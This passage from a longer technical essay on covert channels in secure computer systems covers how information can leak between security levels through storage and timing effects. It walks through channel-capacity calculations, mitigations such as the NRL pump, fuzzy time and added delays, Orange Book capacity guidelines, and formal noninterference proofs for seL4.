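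Lipner was a little too optimistic about storage channels. He had suggested that either the Bell–LaPadula rule, which forbids writing data to a lower level, or the "high water mark" rule, which gives each new file the highest classification of anything its creator has read, would close them. Saltzer (1975) replied in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, an informal working paper, that the high water mark rule can itself create a storage channel. If low-level programs can detect that a secret file exists, a confined program can send them a 10-bit message by choosing how many files to create, from 0 to 1,023. Saltzer thought the Bell–LaPadula rule avoided this problem, but Millen's disk quota example shows that a kernel can satisfy that model and still have a storage channel.

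An analyst can fix mistakes of this kind by extending the matrix's list of states that the machine stores. The number of files and the amount of free space are two such states, and they can be added as soon as someone notices them. The machine's storage is finite, so the list is finite too, even if it is long and easy to get wrong.

The list of clocks that a receiver could use is open-ended. It includes a hardware clock, a counter, the order of two disk requests and a person with a watch, and someone can add another clock without changing the system. Wray offered a method for constructing all the timing channels in a computer system, but an analyst who compares clocks has to know which clocks exist. A defence against timing channels is therefore more reliable if it controls the events that the sender can influence. If the payroll system delivers the reply at a fixed time, whatever the pay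 module does, the receiver learns nothing from the reply's timing, however good its clock is.

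## How much a covert channel can carry

If the timing of the payroll system's reply can vary even slightly, a designer needs to know how many bits the variation can carry. Noninterference doesn't provide a way to calculate that number, but Shannon's theory does. However, Shannon's theory describes a channel with one input and one output, and a computer has many users who act in no fixed order.

### From a machine to a channel

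*Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) showed how to treat a shared computer as a Shannon channel. The computer is in one of a set of states, each command can move it to another state, and what a user sees depends on the current state. To measure the flow from Ruth to Paul, Millen divided time into trials, each of which ends when Paul receives an output, which is also the channel's output. The channel's input is the whole sequence of commands Ruth has entered since Paul's previous output, because he cannot observe the effect of each command separately. Commands from the other users, including Paul, determine how noisy the channel is.

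With this translation, Millen proved that noninterference implies zero mutual information, provided that Ruth's commands are independent of everyone else's. This condition is needed because users can also be linked outside the machine. If a third user, Ann, copied everything Ruth did, Paul could learn about Ruth by watching Ann, but this would not be a fault in the machine.

A system can fail noninterference and still leak no information. Millen's example is a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that starts in state 0. Its three users, Ruth, Paul and Ann, each have a single command, which flips the state, and all of them can see the state. The machine fails noninterference because one command from Ruth changes what Paul sees. But the state shows only whether the total number of commands is even or odd. Suppose Paul does not know how many commands Ann has entered, and the number is as likely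 to be even as odd. Then the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever Ruth does, and Paul learns nothing about her commands.

If Paul does know Ann's number, he can work out from the state whether Ruth entered an even or an odd number of commands, so the capacity is one bit per trial. For the cases in between, let q be the probability that the other users' commands add up to an even number. The capacity is 1 − H(q), the same formula as for the channel that flips bits.

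The same machine can therefore have any capacity from zero to one bit per trial, depending on what Ann does and what Paul knows about it. Millen called noninterference pessimistic because it amounts to assuming that an attacker knows or controls everything the other users do. He compared it with a 1986 model by Sutherland, in which information flows only if an observation rules out some possibility. The state of the flipping machine never rules out an even or an odd number of commands from Ruth, so under Sutherland's model no information flows to an observer who sees only the state. This is too optimistic if q is 0.9, because Paul can then guess correctly nine times in ten whether the number was even or odd, and the capacity is about 0.53 bits per trial.

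For real computers, Millen suggested dividing the other users' commands into those an attacker might control and those that are random. An analyst can treat the random ones as a load on the system, as engineers do when predicting performance. The calculated capacity is accurate only if the assumed load is, so a figure for a busy afternoon does not apply at night, when the users who supplied the noise have gone home.

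A memoryless channel has zero capacity if and only if every input gives the receiver the same distribution of outputs. If two inputs give even slightly different distributions, a sender can use each of them half the time. The output then depends on the input, so the mutual information is above zero, and so is the capacity.

### Bits per unit of time

How fast a secret gets out depends on how often Paul looks as well as on the capacity in bits per trial. If he looks very often, Ruth usually has no time to enter a command between looks. If he looks very rarely, each trial may deliver nearly the maximum number of bits, but the number of bits per second falls towards zero.

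Timing channels add a complication, since their symbols take different lengths of time to send. Moskowitz and Kang therefore define capacity per unit of time as

C = max I(X;Y) / E(T),

where T is the time that a symbol takes and E(T) is its average. The maximum is again over all distributions of the input X, but the sender now has a reason to favour quick symbols. The Orange Book calls a channel's rate its bandwidth. Moskowitz and Kang objected to this, because in communication engineering bandwidth means the range of frequencies that a signal occupies, which is only one of the things that determine capacity.

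*An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes a processor that serves two queues in turn, one for high-level jobs and one for low-level jobs. Suppose every job takes one tick, a fixed unit of time, to run. A low-level program submits jobs and measures how long each one takes to come back. A job comes back after one tick if no high-level job was waiting, and after two if the processor had to serve one first. A high-level program can therefore send a 0 by staying idle and a 1 by submitting a job.

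If no other program interferes, this channel has no noise, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the input, H(p), where p is the proportion of 0s. A symbol takes 2 − p ticks on average, so the sender maximises the rate H(p)/(2 − p). Using 0 and 1 equally often gives 1/1.5, or about 0.667 bits per tick. The rate is highest, at about 0.694 bits per tick, when the sender uses 0 about 61.8% of the time. Each symbol then carries about 0.959 bits instead of 1, but takes only 1.382 ticks on average instead of 1.5.

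Counting messages gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. Let N(n) be the number of different messages that last exactly n ticks. Every such message ends either with a 0, which took the last tick, or with a 1, which took the last two. So N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2), the rule for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...). The ratio between neighbouring Fibonacci numbers approaches the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 or about 1.618. Each extra tick therefore multiplies the number of possible messages by about 1.618, which adds log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694, bits. With a tick of one millisecond, the high-level program could send 694 bits a second and leak a 128-bit encryption key in about a fifth of a second.

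Other high-level programs make the channel noisy. If one of them submits a job while the sender is idle, the receiver waits two ticks and reads a 1 where the sender meant 0. The opposite error cannot happen, because nobody can cancel the sender's job. If 10% of the 0s turn into 1s, maximising the same ratio gives about 0.49 bits per tick, and if half do, it gives about 0.18. Moskowitz and colleagues proved that the capacity of such a channel is always the logarithm of a root of a three-term equation, so an analyst can calculate it without searching over input distributions.

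The same paper finds a channel of this type in a ring network with three stations, cleared for low, medium and high information. A station may transmit only while it holds a token, which the stations pass round the ring. If each hop takes time t, the token returns to the low station after 3t when the others have nothing to send, and after 6t when the medium station sends a message to the high station. The rules allow that message because it goes upwards, but the medium station can signal to the low one by choosing whether to send it.

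A sender with more than two delays to choose from can send more bits per tick. If the reply could take any whole number of ticks, the number of possible messages would double with each extra tick of transmission time, so the capacity of the noiseless channel would be one bit per tick.

### A queue as a timing channel

In the processor example, the sender controls how long the receiver waits. On a network, a sender can often control only when it sends each packet, a small unit of data. A device on the route then forwards the packets one at a time, in order of arrival, and takes a varying amount of time over each. The sender encodes the message in the times when packets arrive at the device, but the receiver can observe only when they leave.

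In *Bits through queues* (1996), Anantharam and Verdú showed that, for a given average service time, the capacity of this channel is lowest when service times follow the exponential distribution. Under that distribution, knowing how long a packet has been in service does not help predict how much longer it will take. The capacity is then 1/e nats per average service time. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the queue can carry about 0.53 bits in the average time it takes to serve one packet.

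This is the minimum over all service-time distributions with the same average, so a defender can't get below it by choosing a different one. A perfectly regular server would be much worse for the defender. Packets that arrived far enough apart would leave with exactly the same spacing, and only the precision of the clocks would limit how much information that spacing could carry.

How much a sender can convey through packet timing depends on how fast it sends. *Covert Bits Through Queues* (Mukherjee and Ulukus, 2016) restates the result that when packets pass at a rate of λ a second through a server that can handle μ a second, their timing can carry λ ln(μ/λ) nats a second. When λ is small, packets rarely have to wait for one another, so each one's timing is informative, but there are few of them. When λ is close to μ, a queue builds up, and the departure times mostly reflect how quickly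 the server works through it. The best rate is μ/e, or about 37% of what the server can handle. For a server that can handle 1,000 packets a second, that is about 368 packets a second, and their timing would convey about 531 bits a second, whatever the packets contained.

A link can carry more information than its designers intended, because the timing of packets carries information as well as their contents. Anantharam and Verdu (1994) showed that a server handling μ single-bit packets a second can convey more than μ bits a second.

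A queue is not a memoryless channel, because one packet can delay the next. The formula that maximises I(X;Y) for a single use therefore does not apply, and the proof needs more general methods. Sundaresan and Verdú, in *Robust decoding for timing channels*, showed that the receiver can use the same decoding method for any server whose service times are statistically steady, and still reach μ/e nats a second. An attacker therefore does not have to know the distribution of service times. If the server adds delays to jam the channel, and these are as long on average as the service itself, the rate they proved achievable falls by half.

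Anantharam and Verdú also found that feedback, which tells the sender when each packet has left, does not raise the capacity of the exponential queue. *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) showed that feedback does raise capacity when service times have an upper limit.

### Why weak effects are enough

The processor and the queue give the receiver a fairly clear signal, but many physical effects of a program are much fainter. Suppose the signal is so faint that the receiver misreads almost half the bits. This is the bit-flipping channel with a flip probability of 1/2 − ε, where ε is small, and its capacity is 1 − H(1/2 − ε).

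The entropy H(p) reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 1/2. Its slope there is zero, so a small change in p has no effect to first order. The second derivative at that point is −4/ln 2, and half of this multiplied by ε² gives the first correction:

H(1/2 − ε) ≈ 1 − (2/ln 2) ε².

The capacity is therefore

C ≈ (2/ln 2) ε² ≈ 2.89 ε² bits per use.

At ε = 0.01, the receiver reads 51 of every 100 symbols correctly, compared with 50 by guessing. The capacity is about 0.00029 bits per use, or about 0.29 bits a second if the programs can use the channel 1,000 times a second. At that rate, the tax program could send the woman's income bracket, which takes four bits, in about 14 seconds, and a 128-bit key in about seven and a half minutes. In practice both would take slightly longer, because codes approach capacity only when messages are long.

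Even a crude program could send 128 bits in about 29 minutes by simple repetition. Sending each bit about 13,500 times would make it 99% reliable, so perhaps one of the 128 would arrive wrong.

The capacity depends on the square of ε, so weakening an effect slows a leak more than proportionally. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, sending the key takes over 12 hours. But the square rule applies only when both readings are possible whatever the sender does. In the processor example, a reply after one tick can only mean that the sender was idle. A rare but unambiguous effect like this can be more dangerous than a constant faint one. Suppose a channel has symbols of equal length, and one input produces an unmistakable signal 1% of the time while the other never does. The capacity is about 0.0053 bits per use, around 18 times that of the bit-flipping channel at ε = 0.01. At 1,000 uses a second, sending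 the key takes about 24 seconds.

The calculation for the bit-flipping channel rests on three assumptions:

- The programs can use the channel many times. If the tax program runs for only one second, the 1,000 uses carry 0.29 bits between them.
- The noise is known and steady. If the flip probability drifted from just below one half to just above it, the receiver would start to read more 0s as 1s than as 0s, and a long run of repetitions could cancel out.
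- The two programs are synchronised, so the receiver knows which reading belongs to which symbol. With an effect this faint, no single reading can show the receiver that it has lost its place.

A sender can partly compensate, for example by including test symbols the receiver already knows, but these use up part of the capacity, so the leak takes longer. A defender who relies on one of the assumptions failing has to show that it fails badly enough to matter.

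### Short secrets

Capacity is the highest rate a channel can sustain in the long run. A channel with zero capacity can still deliver the four bits needed to reveal the woman's income bracket.

Moskowitz and Kang give the example of a noiseless channel with two symbols. The first use takes one tick, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks. The average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which tends to zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the channel can send any message without error, and four bits take only 15 ticks.

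With a tick of one millisecond, the income bracket would leak in 15 milliseconds. A 20-bit message would take about 17 minutes, a 30-bit message about 12 days and a 40-bit message about 35 years. Zero capacity correctly indicates that nobody could copy a large file this way, but it does not rule out leaking a short secret.

The second example is a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, because 100 bits averaged over unlimited time comes to zero bits per tick.

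Neither example contradicts the exact condition for zero capacity, because neither channel is memoryless. In both, a symbol's effect depends on how many symbols came before it. A memoryless channel with zero capacity transmits no information, even on the first use. An analyst who calculates a capacity of zero must therefore check that the channel behaves the same way on every use before concluding that it is safe.

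Moskowitz and Kang proposed a small message criterion to supplement capacity. It states what leakage the owner of a system will tolerate, in terms of three parameters:

- the length of the message in bits;
- the time it takes to send;
- the fidelity with which it arrives, as a percentage.

The owner might, for instance, accept that a 10-bit message could leak over a week but not within a second. The limits can also become stricter when the system handles more sensitive data. The third parameter matters because some messages survive errors better than others. A picture with a tenth of its bits wrong may still be recognisable, while a 128-bit key with 13 wrong bits will not decrypt anything until those bits are corrected.

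The criterion is incomplete, because Moskowitz and Kang gave no rule for choosing the three numbers and did not define fidelity precisely. For very short messages, the owner would also have to allow for guessing, since a random guess at a four-bit secret is right one time in 16 without any channel.

Later writers have not always used the term "small message criterion" in the same way. In *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, Hélouët and Roumy (2011) take it to mean that the two parties can transfer a message of any size in a bounded time. That is nearly the opposite of the original idea, which was to catch channels that can send only a little information.

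Hélouët and Roumy argue that a violation of noninterference is not enough to make a covert channel. In one of their examples, the first user can perform a single action, after which the second user can start to work. The second user learns that the action has happened, but this can happen only once per run, so the pair cannot use it to send a long message. Hélouët and Roumy count a covert channel only where two users can make the system behave like a memoryless channel with a capacity above zero.

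Their definition suits someone worried about a program smuggling out large amounts of data. It would be a poor guide for protecting the answer to a yes-or-no question, which a single use of the channel is enough to leak. The definition also depends on the system not being restarted, and they say themselves that a model should include any resets. If Moskowitz and Kang's second channel started afresh every morning, it would leak 100 bits a day.

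In *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, Carrara and Adams (2016) classify the systems being protected as fixed-source or continuous-source. A fixed-source system, such as a computer that stores an encryption key, is compromised if a channel can communicate a small, fixed amount of information. A continuous-source system, such as a computer that handles a live video feed, is compromised only if the channel can sustain a high enough rate. Carrara and Adams challenge the use of Shannon capacity as the standard measure and propose another, steganographic capacity, particularly for fixed sources.

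Capacity is still a reasonable measure for the video feed, because a channel that carries 0.29 bits a second could never keep up with it. The threat to the key depends on whether the channel can deliver 128 bits while the key is still in use. A channel that takes seven and a half minutes is a serious threat to a key that stays the same for a year, but much less of one to a key that changes every minute.

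### Channels that work only together

A calculation can also be wrong because it leaves out some of what the receiver can see. In Browne's small system, for example, the three outputs reveal information only when all three are observed together. The mechanism is easier to follow in a version without noise.

Suppose a system holds one secret bit and produces three public outputs at every tick. It chooses the first two outputs by tossing two fair coins. It then sets the third so that the number of 1s is even if the secret bit is 0 and odd if the secret bit is 1. For example, if the coins give 1 and 0, the third output is 1 for a secret 0 and 0 for a secret 1.

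Any one or two of the outputs are completely random, whatever the secret is. But a receiver who sees all three can read the secret bit without error by counting the 1s. The joint channel therefore carries one bit per tick, the maximum for a single secret bit.

Browne's own system adds noise to this pattern, so a receiver has to watch for several ticks to be confident of the secret. Millen's flipping machine has the same structure. Paul may learn nothing about Ruth from the state alone, and he learns nothing about her from Ann's commands alone, but from both together he can work out whether Ruth entered an even or an odd number of commands.

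Adding the capacities of separate channels is therefore an unreliable way to find their combined capacity. The sum can be too low, as it is here, where three channels that each have zero capacity together carry one bit. It can also be too high. If two outputs copy the same secret bit, each has a capacity of one bit per tick, but someone who watches both still learns only one bit per tick.

Browne proved that for any number of inputs and any number m of outputs, there is a system in which every channel with fewer than m outputs has zero capacity but some channel with all m outputs has nonzero capacity. The proof starts with a system whose outputs are completely random. It then makes output combinations with an even number of 1s slightly more likely and those with an odd number slightly less likely, by an amount that depends on the secret inputs.

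This makes testing laborious. A system with 20 outputs has more than a million combinations of outputs, and a leak could appear only when all 20 are examined together. Browne hoped statistics might help. The joint channel in his construction had a small capacity, which seemed to shrink as the numbers of inputs and outputs grew, and he suspected this was generally true of dependencies hidden among many variables. If so, an analyst who tested a large random sample of channels and found only low capacities could put a limit on the chance of having missed a high-capacity one.

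The parity example shows that this can't hold in general. A system with 20 outputs could set 19 of them by coin toss and choose the last to make the total number of 1s even or odd, depending on the bit being sent. Any 19 outputs would be random, yet all 20 together would carry one bit per tick. No sample of smaller channels, however large, would reveal the leak, so an analyst needs to know how the system produces its outputs to rule it out.

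## Why covert channels are reduced more often than removed

Once an analyst has found and measured a covert channel, the system's designer has to decide whether to close it. Closing it usually takes away something that the owner wants. Moskowitz and Kang therefore put forward the hypothesis that nobody can ever totally eliminate covert channels from many practical high-assurance systems, which have to be fast and reliable as well as secure. The argument has five steps:

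1. Programs that do useful work together share resources, or need to tell each other that data have arrived.
2. If one program can affect something that another can observe, the first can use the effect to send a signal.
3. To remove the signal, the designer has to make the service that the second program gets independent of what the first one demands.
4. This independence costs speed, equipment or reliability.
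5. Owners will pay some of this cost, but not all of it.

The owner then has to live with channels of reduced capacity.

The link between an observable effect and a signal follows from Shannon's theory. But what a system must give up to achieve independence, and how much its owners will accept giving up, depend on engineering and budgets. Both vary between systems, and a better design can change them. The argument is therefore a claim about practice, not an impossibility theorem. In their conclusion, Moskowitz and Kang drop the word "many" and apply the claim to high-assurance systems in general, but their examples support only the narrower version.

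### What independence costs

Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann, in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, use processor scheduling to show how removing a channel can waste capacity. Suppose secret programs get the first half of every second and public programs get the second half. This schedule reveals nothing about the secret programs to the public ones, because the public share never changes. But when no secret program is ready to run, the processor sits idle for half a second while public programs wait. Letting public programs use the idle time would make the system more efficient, but it would also reveal when the secret programs were busy.

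An owner could instead buy a processor so fast that even the heaviest load never used it up. Nobody would then have to wait, so the channel would disappear. But fixed shares would work just as well on such a machine and waste the same amount of processor time.

The performance loss can be greater on a machine with several processors, where programs can signal by slowing each other's access to memory. The National Computer Security Center suggests running programs at the same time only if they have the same security level. Little processing capacity is lost if many programs at one level are waiting, but all the processors except one sit idle if every waiting program has a different level.

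Some channels are easy to deal with. Many systems number programs in the order in which they start, so a receiver can start two programs and check whether their numbers are consecutive. The sender can signal by choosing whether to start another program in between. The Center estimates the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. Assigning the numbers at random can make that capacity negligible with hardly any loss of speed. This change causes little disruption because programs rarely need consecutive numbers, but a signal that legitimate programs need is much harder to remove.

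### The payroll system without a reply

The payroll database has a covert channel because the high-level pay module chooses when to send the reply that the low-level program waits for before resetting an employee's hours. Moskowitz and Kang describe a proposed solution that works as follows:

1. The low-level program signals the pay module to calculate the wages.
2. A trusted filter between the two levels immediately returns an empty reply, and blocks anything that the pay module tries to send back.
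3. The low-level program resets the hours, which the database records as a new version while keeping the old one.
4. The pay module reads the old version when it is ready, and the low-level program does not find out that it has done so.

This closes the channel, because the empty reply comes at the same time whatever the pay module does. But the low-level program can no longer check whether its message arrived. If the pay module has crashed, the program resets the hours anyway. If it were waiting for a genuine reply, it would detect that none had come and could try again or leave the hours alone.

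Storage is also limited, so the database cannot keep old versions forever, and it is not allowed to receive any information about whether the pay module has read them. If the pay module is slow, the correct version may be deleted before the module reads it, and the employee may get the wrong pay.

More equipment can restore some of the lost reliability. Proctor and Neumann note that a system could reserve enough high-level resources for every message that might arrive, so that a sender would not need to check for room. They add that this is hard to implement and may waste a great deal of capacity. The designer of the payroll system can therefore choose between a covert channel, occasional wrong payments and a large reserve of mostly idle equipment.

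### A vote among 15 users

Moskowitz and Kang's other example shows how much performance a designer may have to give up to reduce a channel's capacity. A database keeps copies of low-level data at higher levels, and all the copies must change together. When a low-level user wants to update an item, the users who hold the higher copies vote to commit or abort, and the update goes ahead only if they all vote to commit. A trusted program counts the votes and tells the low-level user only the result. This procedure is known as two-phase commit.

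One high-level user can still send a message by voting. A vote to abort always blocks the update, and the low-level user reads this as 1. A vote to commit stands for 0, but it gets through only if nobody else aborts. Suppose there are 13 other voters, each of whom aborts with probability p. The chance that a 0 arrives correctly is then

q = (1 − p)¹³.

This is called a Z-channel, because only one of its two symbols can arrive wrong. If the sender votes to commit a fraction x of the time, the low-level user sees a commit with probability xq. The remaining uncertainty comes only from the sender's votes to commit, so the mutual information is H(xq) − xH(q). Choosing the best x gives the standard formula for the capacity:

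C = log₂(1 + q(1 − q)^((1−q)/q)).

The system can add noise by aborting more updates at random, which raises p, but this also delays honest users. If nobody is using the channel, each of the 15 users, including the one who wants the update, independently aborts with probability p, so an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − p)¹⁵. If each attempt takes one tick, the average wait for a successful update is 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ ticks.

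| Chance that each user aborts | Capacity (bits per tick) | Average wait for an update (ticks) | Time to leak a 128-bit key (ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 128 |
| 0.05 | 0.333 | 2.2 | 385 |
| 0.1 | 0.147 | 4.9 | 869 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 28.4 | 4,310 |

Raising the abort probability from 0.05 to 0.2 divides the channel's capacity by about 11 but multiplies the average wait by about 13, so it slows legitimate work slightly more than the leak. The capacity reaches zero only when the abort probability is 1, and then no update ever succeeds.

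In this system, adding enough noise to close the channel would also stop the work. Other databases may not have the same problem, since a designer might avoid giving high-level users a vote on low-level updates. The example is also idealised, because it ignores any information in the timing of the votes.

### Adding delay

If the designer cannot remove a channel, the simplest remedy is to slow it down. Millen describes a system with a setting that added a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call, which is a program's request to the operating system. A high enough setting can make the channel's capacity as low as the owner likes, though never zero, but it also slows down every legitimate program that makes system calls.

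The National Computer Security Center recommends a more selective delay for channels that work by using up a resource. In the disk quota channel, for example, the receiver gets an error message when the disk is full. Legitimate programs rarely get this error, so the system can delay it without slowing normal work much.

Delaying only one symbol reduces a channel's capacity by less than the length of the delay suggests. Suppose a success and an error each take one tick, so the channel carries one bit per tick, and the designer then makes errors take 100 ticks. A sender who used both symbols equally often would get about 0.02 bits per tick, but one who used the slow symbol only about 3% of the time would get about 0.049. The delay therefore cuts the capacity by a factor of about 20, although errors take 100 times as long. The Center warns that an informal estimate, which assumes equal numbers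 of 0s and 1s, can be too low after a change of this kind.

Deciding where to put the delay can also be difficult. Several system calls may reveal the same state, and one error message may reveal several different states. Delaying each call separately takes more code and is easier to get wrong. A single delay in a function that all the calls share has to be long enough for the fastest of them, so it slows the others more than necessary. A faster computer also needs longer delays to keep the capacity equally low, which is one reason the Center advises making them adjustable.

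### Fuzzy time

Timing channels become less useful if the receiver has a poor clock. Fuzzy time, which W. M. Hu proposed in 1991, builds on Lipner's idea of giving programs only a virtual time. The operating system randomly varies the relationship between this virtual time and real time. A receiver that measures a delay of two milliseconds can't tell whether the real delay was one, two or three. The National Computer Security Center reported that this slowed a VAX computer by only 5–6%, and considered it practical even where speed was important.

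Fuzzy time reduces capacity by adding noise, but a sender can respond by using longer delays or repeating each symbol. The method also leaves storage channels open, since a receiver can notice an error message without measuring time. Blurring the system clock does not affect other clocks the receiver might use, such as a counter or a wristwatch.

A system can also run extra programs whose only purpose is to change shared resources at random. The Center cites an analysis in which these programs reduced the capacity of typical channels by up to about 75%. But they take up resources that legitimate programs could use, and a channel that loses 75% of its capacity takes only four times as long to leak the same secret.

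### The Naval Research Laboratory pump

The pump, a device for sending messages from a low-level program to a high-level one, is a carefully designed compromise of this kind. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) aims to keep the acknowledgements that make communication reliable while reducing the information those acknowledgements could leak.

An ordinary relay stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it to the sender and then delivers it. If the buffer is full, the sender has to wait until the receiver takes a message out. Two programs can use this wait as a covert channel. The high-level receiver lets the buffer fill, then signals to the low-level sender by varying how long it waits before taking out the next message, which controls when the sender gets its next acknowledgement.

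The pump makes this much harder:

1. The low-level program sends a message to the pump and waits.
2. The pump stores the message in its buffer.
3. The pump calculates how long, on average, the high-level program has recently taken to acknowledge a message.
4. The pump waits for a random time before acknowledging the new message. It sets the average of these random times so that the low-level program waits, on average, about as long as the high-level program has been taking.
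5. The pump separately delivers the stored messages to the high-level program, and deletes each one once the high-level program has acknowledged it.

Because both sides work at about the same pace, the buffer seldom fills. If the high-level program slows down to fill it, the average response time rises and the low-level program soon has to slow down too. A single slow response has little effect, because the pump averages it with many others. Honest programs lose almost no speed, since a low-level program cannot keep sending messages faster than the high-level program accepts them.

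The random waits follow the exponential distribution, which has no upper limit. If they were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the high-level program could delay an acknowledgement beyond that maximum, and the low-level program could detect that the delay was deliberate. In practice the pump must eventually stop waiting, but its designers can set a very long timeout.

Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the pump's capacity is at most 1/n of an ordinary relay's, where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. Suppose the fixed overhead of an acknowledgement is one millisecond, which limits the ordinary relay to 1,000 bits a second. A pump with a 100-message buffer would then be limited to 10 bits a second. At that rate, a 128-bit key could still leak in about 13 seconds.

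The argument for the 1/n limit is incomplete. It assumes that the pump averages over at least as many responses as the buffer can hold. Kang and Moskowitz also considered a high-level program that signals through the average without trying to fill the buffer. They called a full analysis of this case quite complicated, and wrote only that they felt the limit still held.

They described the pump as "quasi-secure". Its purpose requires some leakage, because a low-level program can match the pace of a high-level one only if it gets some information about that pace. The owner also has to trust the pump to send only acknowledgements downwards.

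### How slow is slow enough?

If designers are going to leave channels partly open, they need to know how much capacity is acceptable. The Orange Book, in its 1985 edition, suggested some figures. It called 100 bits a second high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and considered less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings. The National Computer Security Center summarised the advice in its 1993 guide:

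- eliminate channels above 0.1 bits a second wherever possible;
- reduce any that remain to one bit a second or less, wherever possible;
- audit the use of channels above 0.1 bits a second;
- ignore slower channels.

Proctor and Neumann say that designers of certain systems had to meet the limit of one bit a second. Millen says that there were never any requirements on capacity, only guidelines, which officials kept revising. The 1993 guide supports Millen. Developers had to search for channels, estimate their capacity and document the results, but the limits on capacity were only recommendations.

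Auditing records events so that someone can detect a leak afterwards, but it does not close the channel. The Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit storage channels, not that anyone audit them. Auditing is also unreliable, because the system call that sends a covert signal may be one that legitimate programs use routinely. Even when auditors find a leak, they may not be able to tell what information was leaked, since the sender can encrypt the message first.

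The Center found the justification for the figures unsatisfactory and gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on what is being kept secret. In the first, a computer processes 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits a second could leak about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection. The Center judged this threat negligible, although the channel runs at 100 times the rate the Orange Book called high.

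In the second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second could leak a key in less than 11 minutes, leaving it exposed for most of the time it is in use. The Center suggested a limit of about 0.002 bits a second, at which a key would take at least eight hours to leak. That limit is one-fiftieth of 0.1 bits a second, the rate below which the general advice was to do nothing.

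Millen made a similar criticism in 1999. By then, few people still used the teletypes that had made 100 bits a second seem fast, and channels through shared hardware could carry thousands of bits a second and were nearly unavoidable. But he also pointed out that an owner's most valuable information was probably a 512-bit encryption key, and asked how long it would stay secret "even at one bit per second". The whole key would leak in about eight and a half minutes at that rate, and in about 85 minutes at 0.1 bits a second. Moskowitz and Kang proposed the small message criterion because a limit on capacity alone cannot protect a short secret.

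### A design with no covert channels

Proctor and Neumann rejected the assumption that practical systems must have covert channels. They thought this belief was itself a major threat to classified information, because it gave developers an excuse to leave unnecessary flaws in their systems. Low capacity did not reassure them, since even a channel that carries a millionth of a bit per second could answer a yes-or-no question in about 12 days.

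One proposed design avoids general-purpose processors that serve several security levels, because they would probably always have some covert channels. Each level would have its own ordinary computers, and the levels would share only simple devices, such as disk drives and network connections.

The main shared device would be a disk drive holding copies of files that higher levels need to read. A low-level computer would put a copy of a file on the drive, and a high-level computer would check from time to time for new copies. The low-level computer would receive no signal showing whether anyone had read the copy.

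An operator would divide the drive's space between the levels and set a fixed timetable. At the start of each period, the drive would serve one particular level. When that level had no more requests, the drive could move on to a higher level, and then to a still higher one, for the rest of the period. A low-level request that arrived after the low level's turn would wait for a later period, whether or not a higher level was using the drive. Low-level programs could therefore affect high-level ones, which the rules allow, but not the other way round.

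The timetable would also fix the disk arm's position at the end of every period. This would close the disk-arm channel, because the next user would find the arm in the same place whatever the previous user had done. The drive would reject any request that it could not finish in time to return the arm to that position.

Like masking, this design keeps the confined programs from determining what an observer sees. But it has drawbacks, which Proctor and Neumann acknowledged. The owner has to buy separate computers for each level. The shared drive is too slow for everyday work, and high-level users may have to wait for new versions of files. The design also gives up reliable delivery from low-level programs to high-level ones, so the payroll program could still not determine when it was safe to reset the hours.

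Proctor and Neumann agree with Moskowitz and Kang that a practical system cannot both provide reliable upward delivery and be completely free of covert channels. Proctor and Neumann thought that many owners could do without reliable delivery if high-level programs read what they needed from copies, but Moskowitz and Kang regarded acknowledgements as essential to a high-assurance database.

Proctor and Neumann wrote in 1992 that they could not be certain such a drive could be built without covert channels, because nobody had tried. Seven years later, Millen reported that it had never been built. He thought this was probably because no sponsor wanted to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

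Millen was writing humorously and offered no evidence for this explanation. The costs could also have put sponsors off. Nobody built the system, but that does not show it would have failed. It does fit the argument that owners are unwilling to accept all the drawbacks of closing every channel.

### Have attackers used covert channels?

How much an owner should spend on reducing covert channels depends partly on whether anyone would exploit them. Millen explained in 1999 that an attack is difficult because the attacker has to plant a program that can find the secret data, encode them and send them out over a long period. A second program has to run at the same time to receive the data, and both must avoid setting off an alarm in the audit records. Researchers had demonstrated working covert channels, but this did not show that anyone had used one to steal information.

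According to Millen's 1999 account, Robert Morris was asked at a workshop whether covert channels had really been used, and he answered only "Yes". His answer is evidence that real attacks had occurred by 1999, but not of how often they occurred, which channels the attackers used or how much they stole. Millen told Muehlhauser that a known attack on classified information is often classified higher than the information itself, which gives victims another reason to keep quiet.

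In the same interview, Millen suggested that covert channels might be the least important concern for users of a typical complex modern system, because it has so many other weaknesses. An attacker who can read a file directly has no reason to send it out one bit at a time. Closing covert channels is therefore most worthwhile in systems where the easier routes are already closed, and the owners of those systems are the least likely to publish what they find.

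## Proofs that a system has no covert channels

Nobody built the disk drive that Proctor and Neumann proposed, so it could not settle whether a useful system can do without covert channels. A better test is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that runs on ordinary processors. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that the kernel enforces a variant of noninterference. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, not just a model of its design, and a proof-checking program verified every step. If practical systems always leak, this proof must leave something out.

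### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only basic services such as memory management and message passing, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. To use it for confinement, the owner divides the machine into partitions. The tax program could run in one partition and the software company's other program in another. A partition can even hold a whole copy of Linux. The kernel gives the partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order, so the programs cannot influence which partition runs next.

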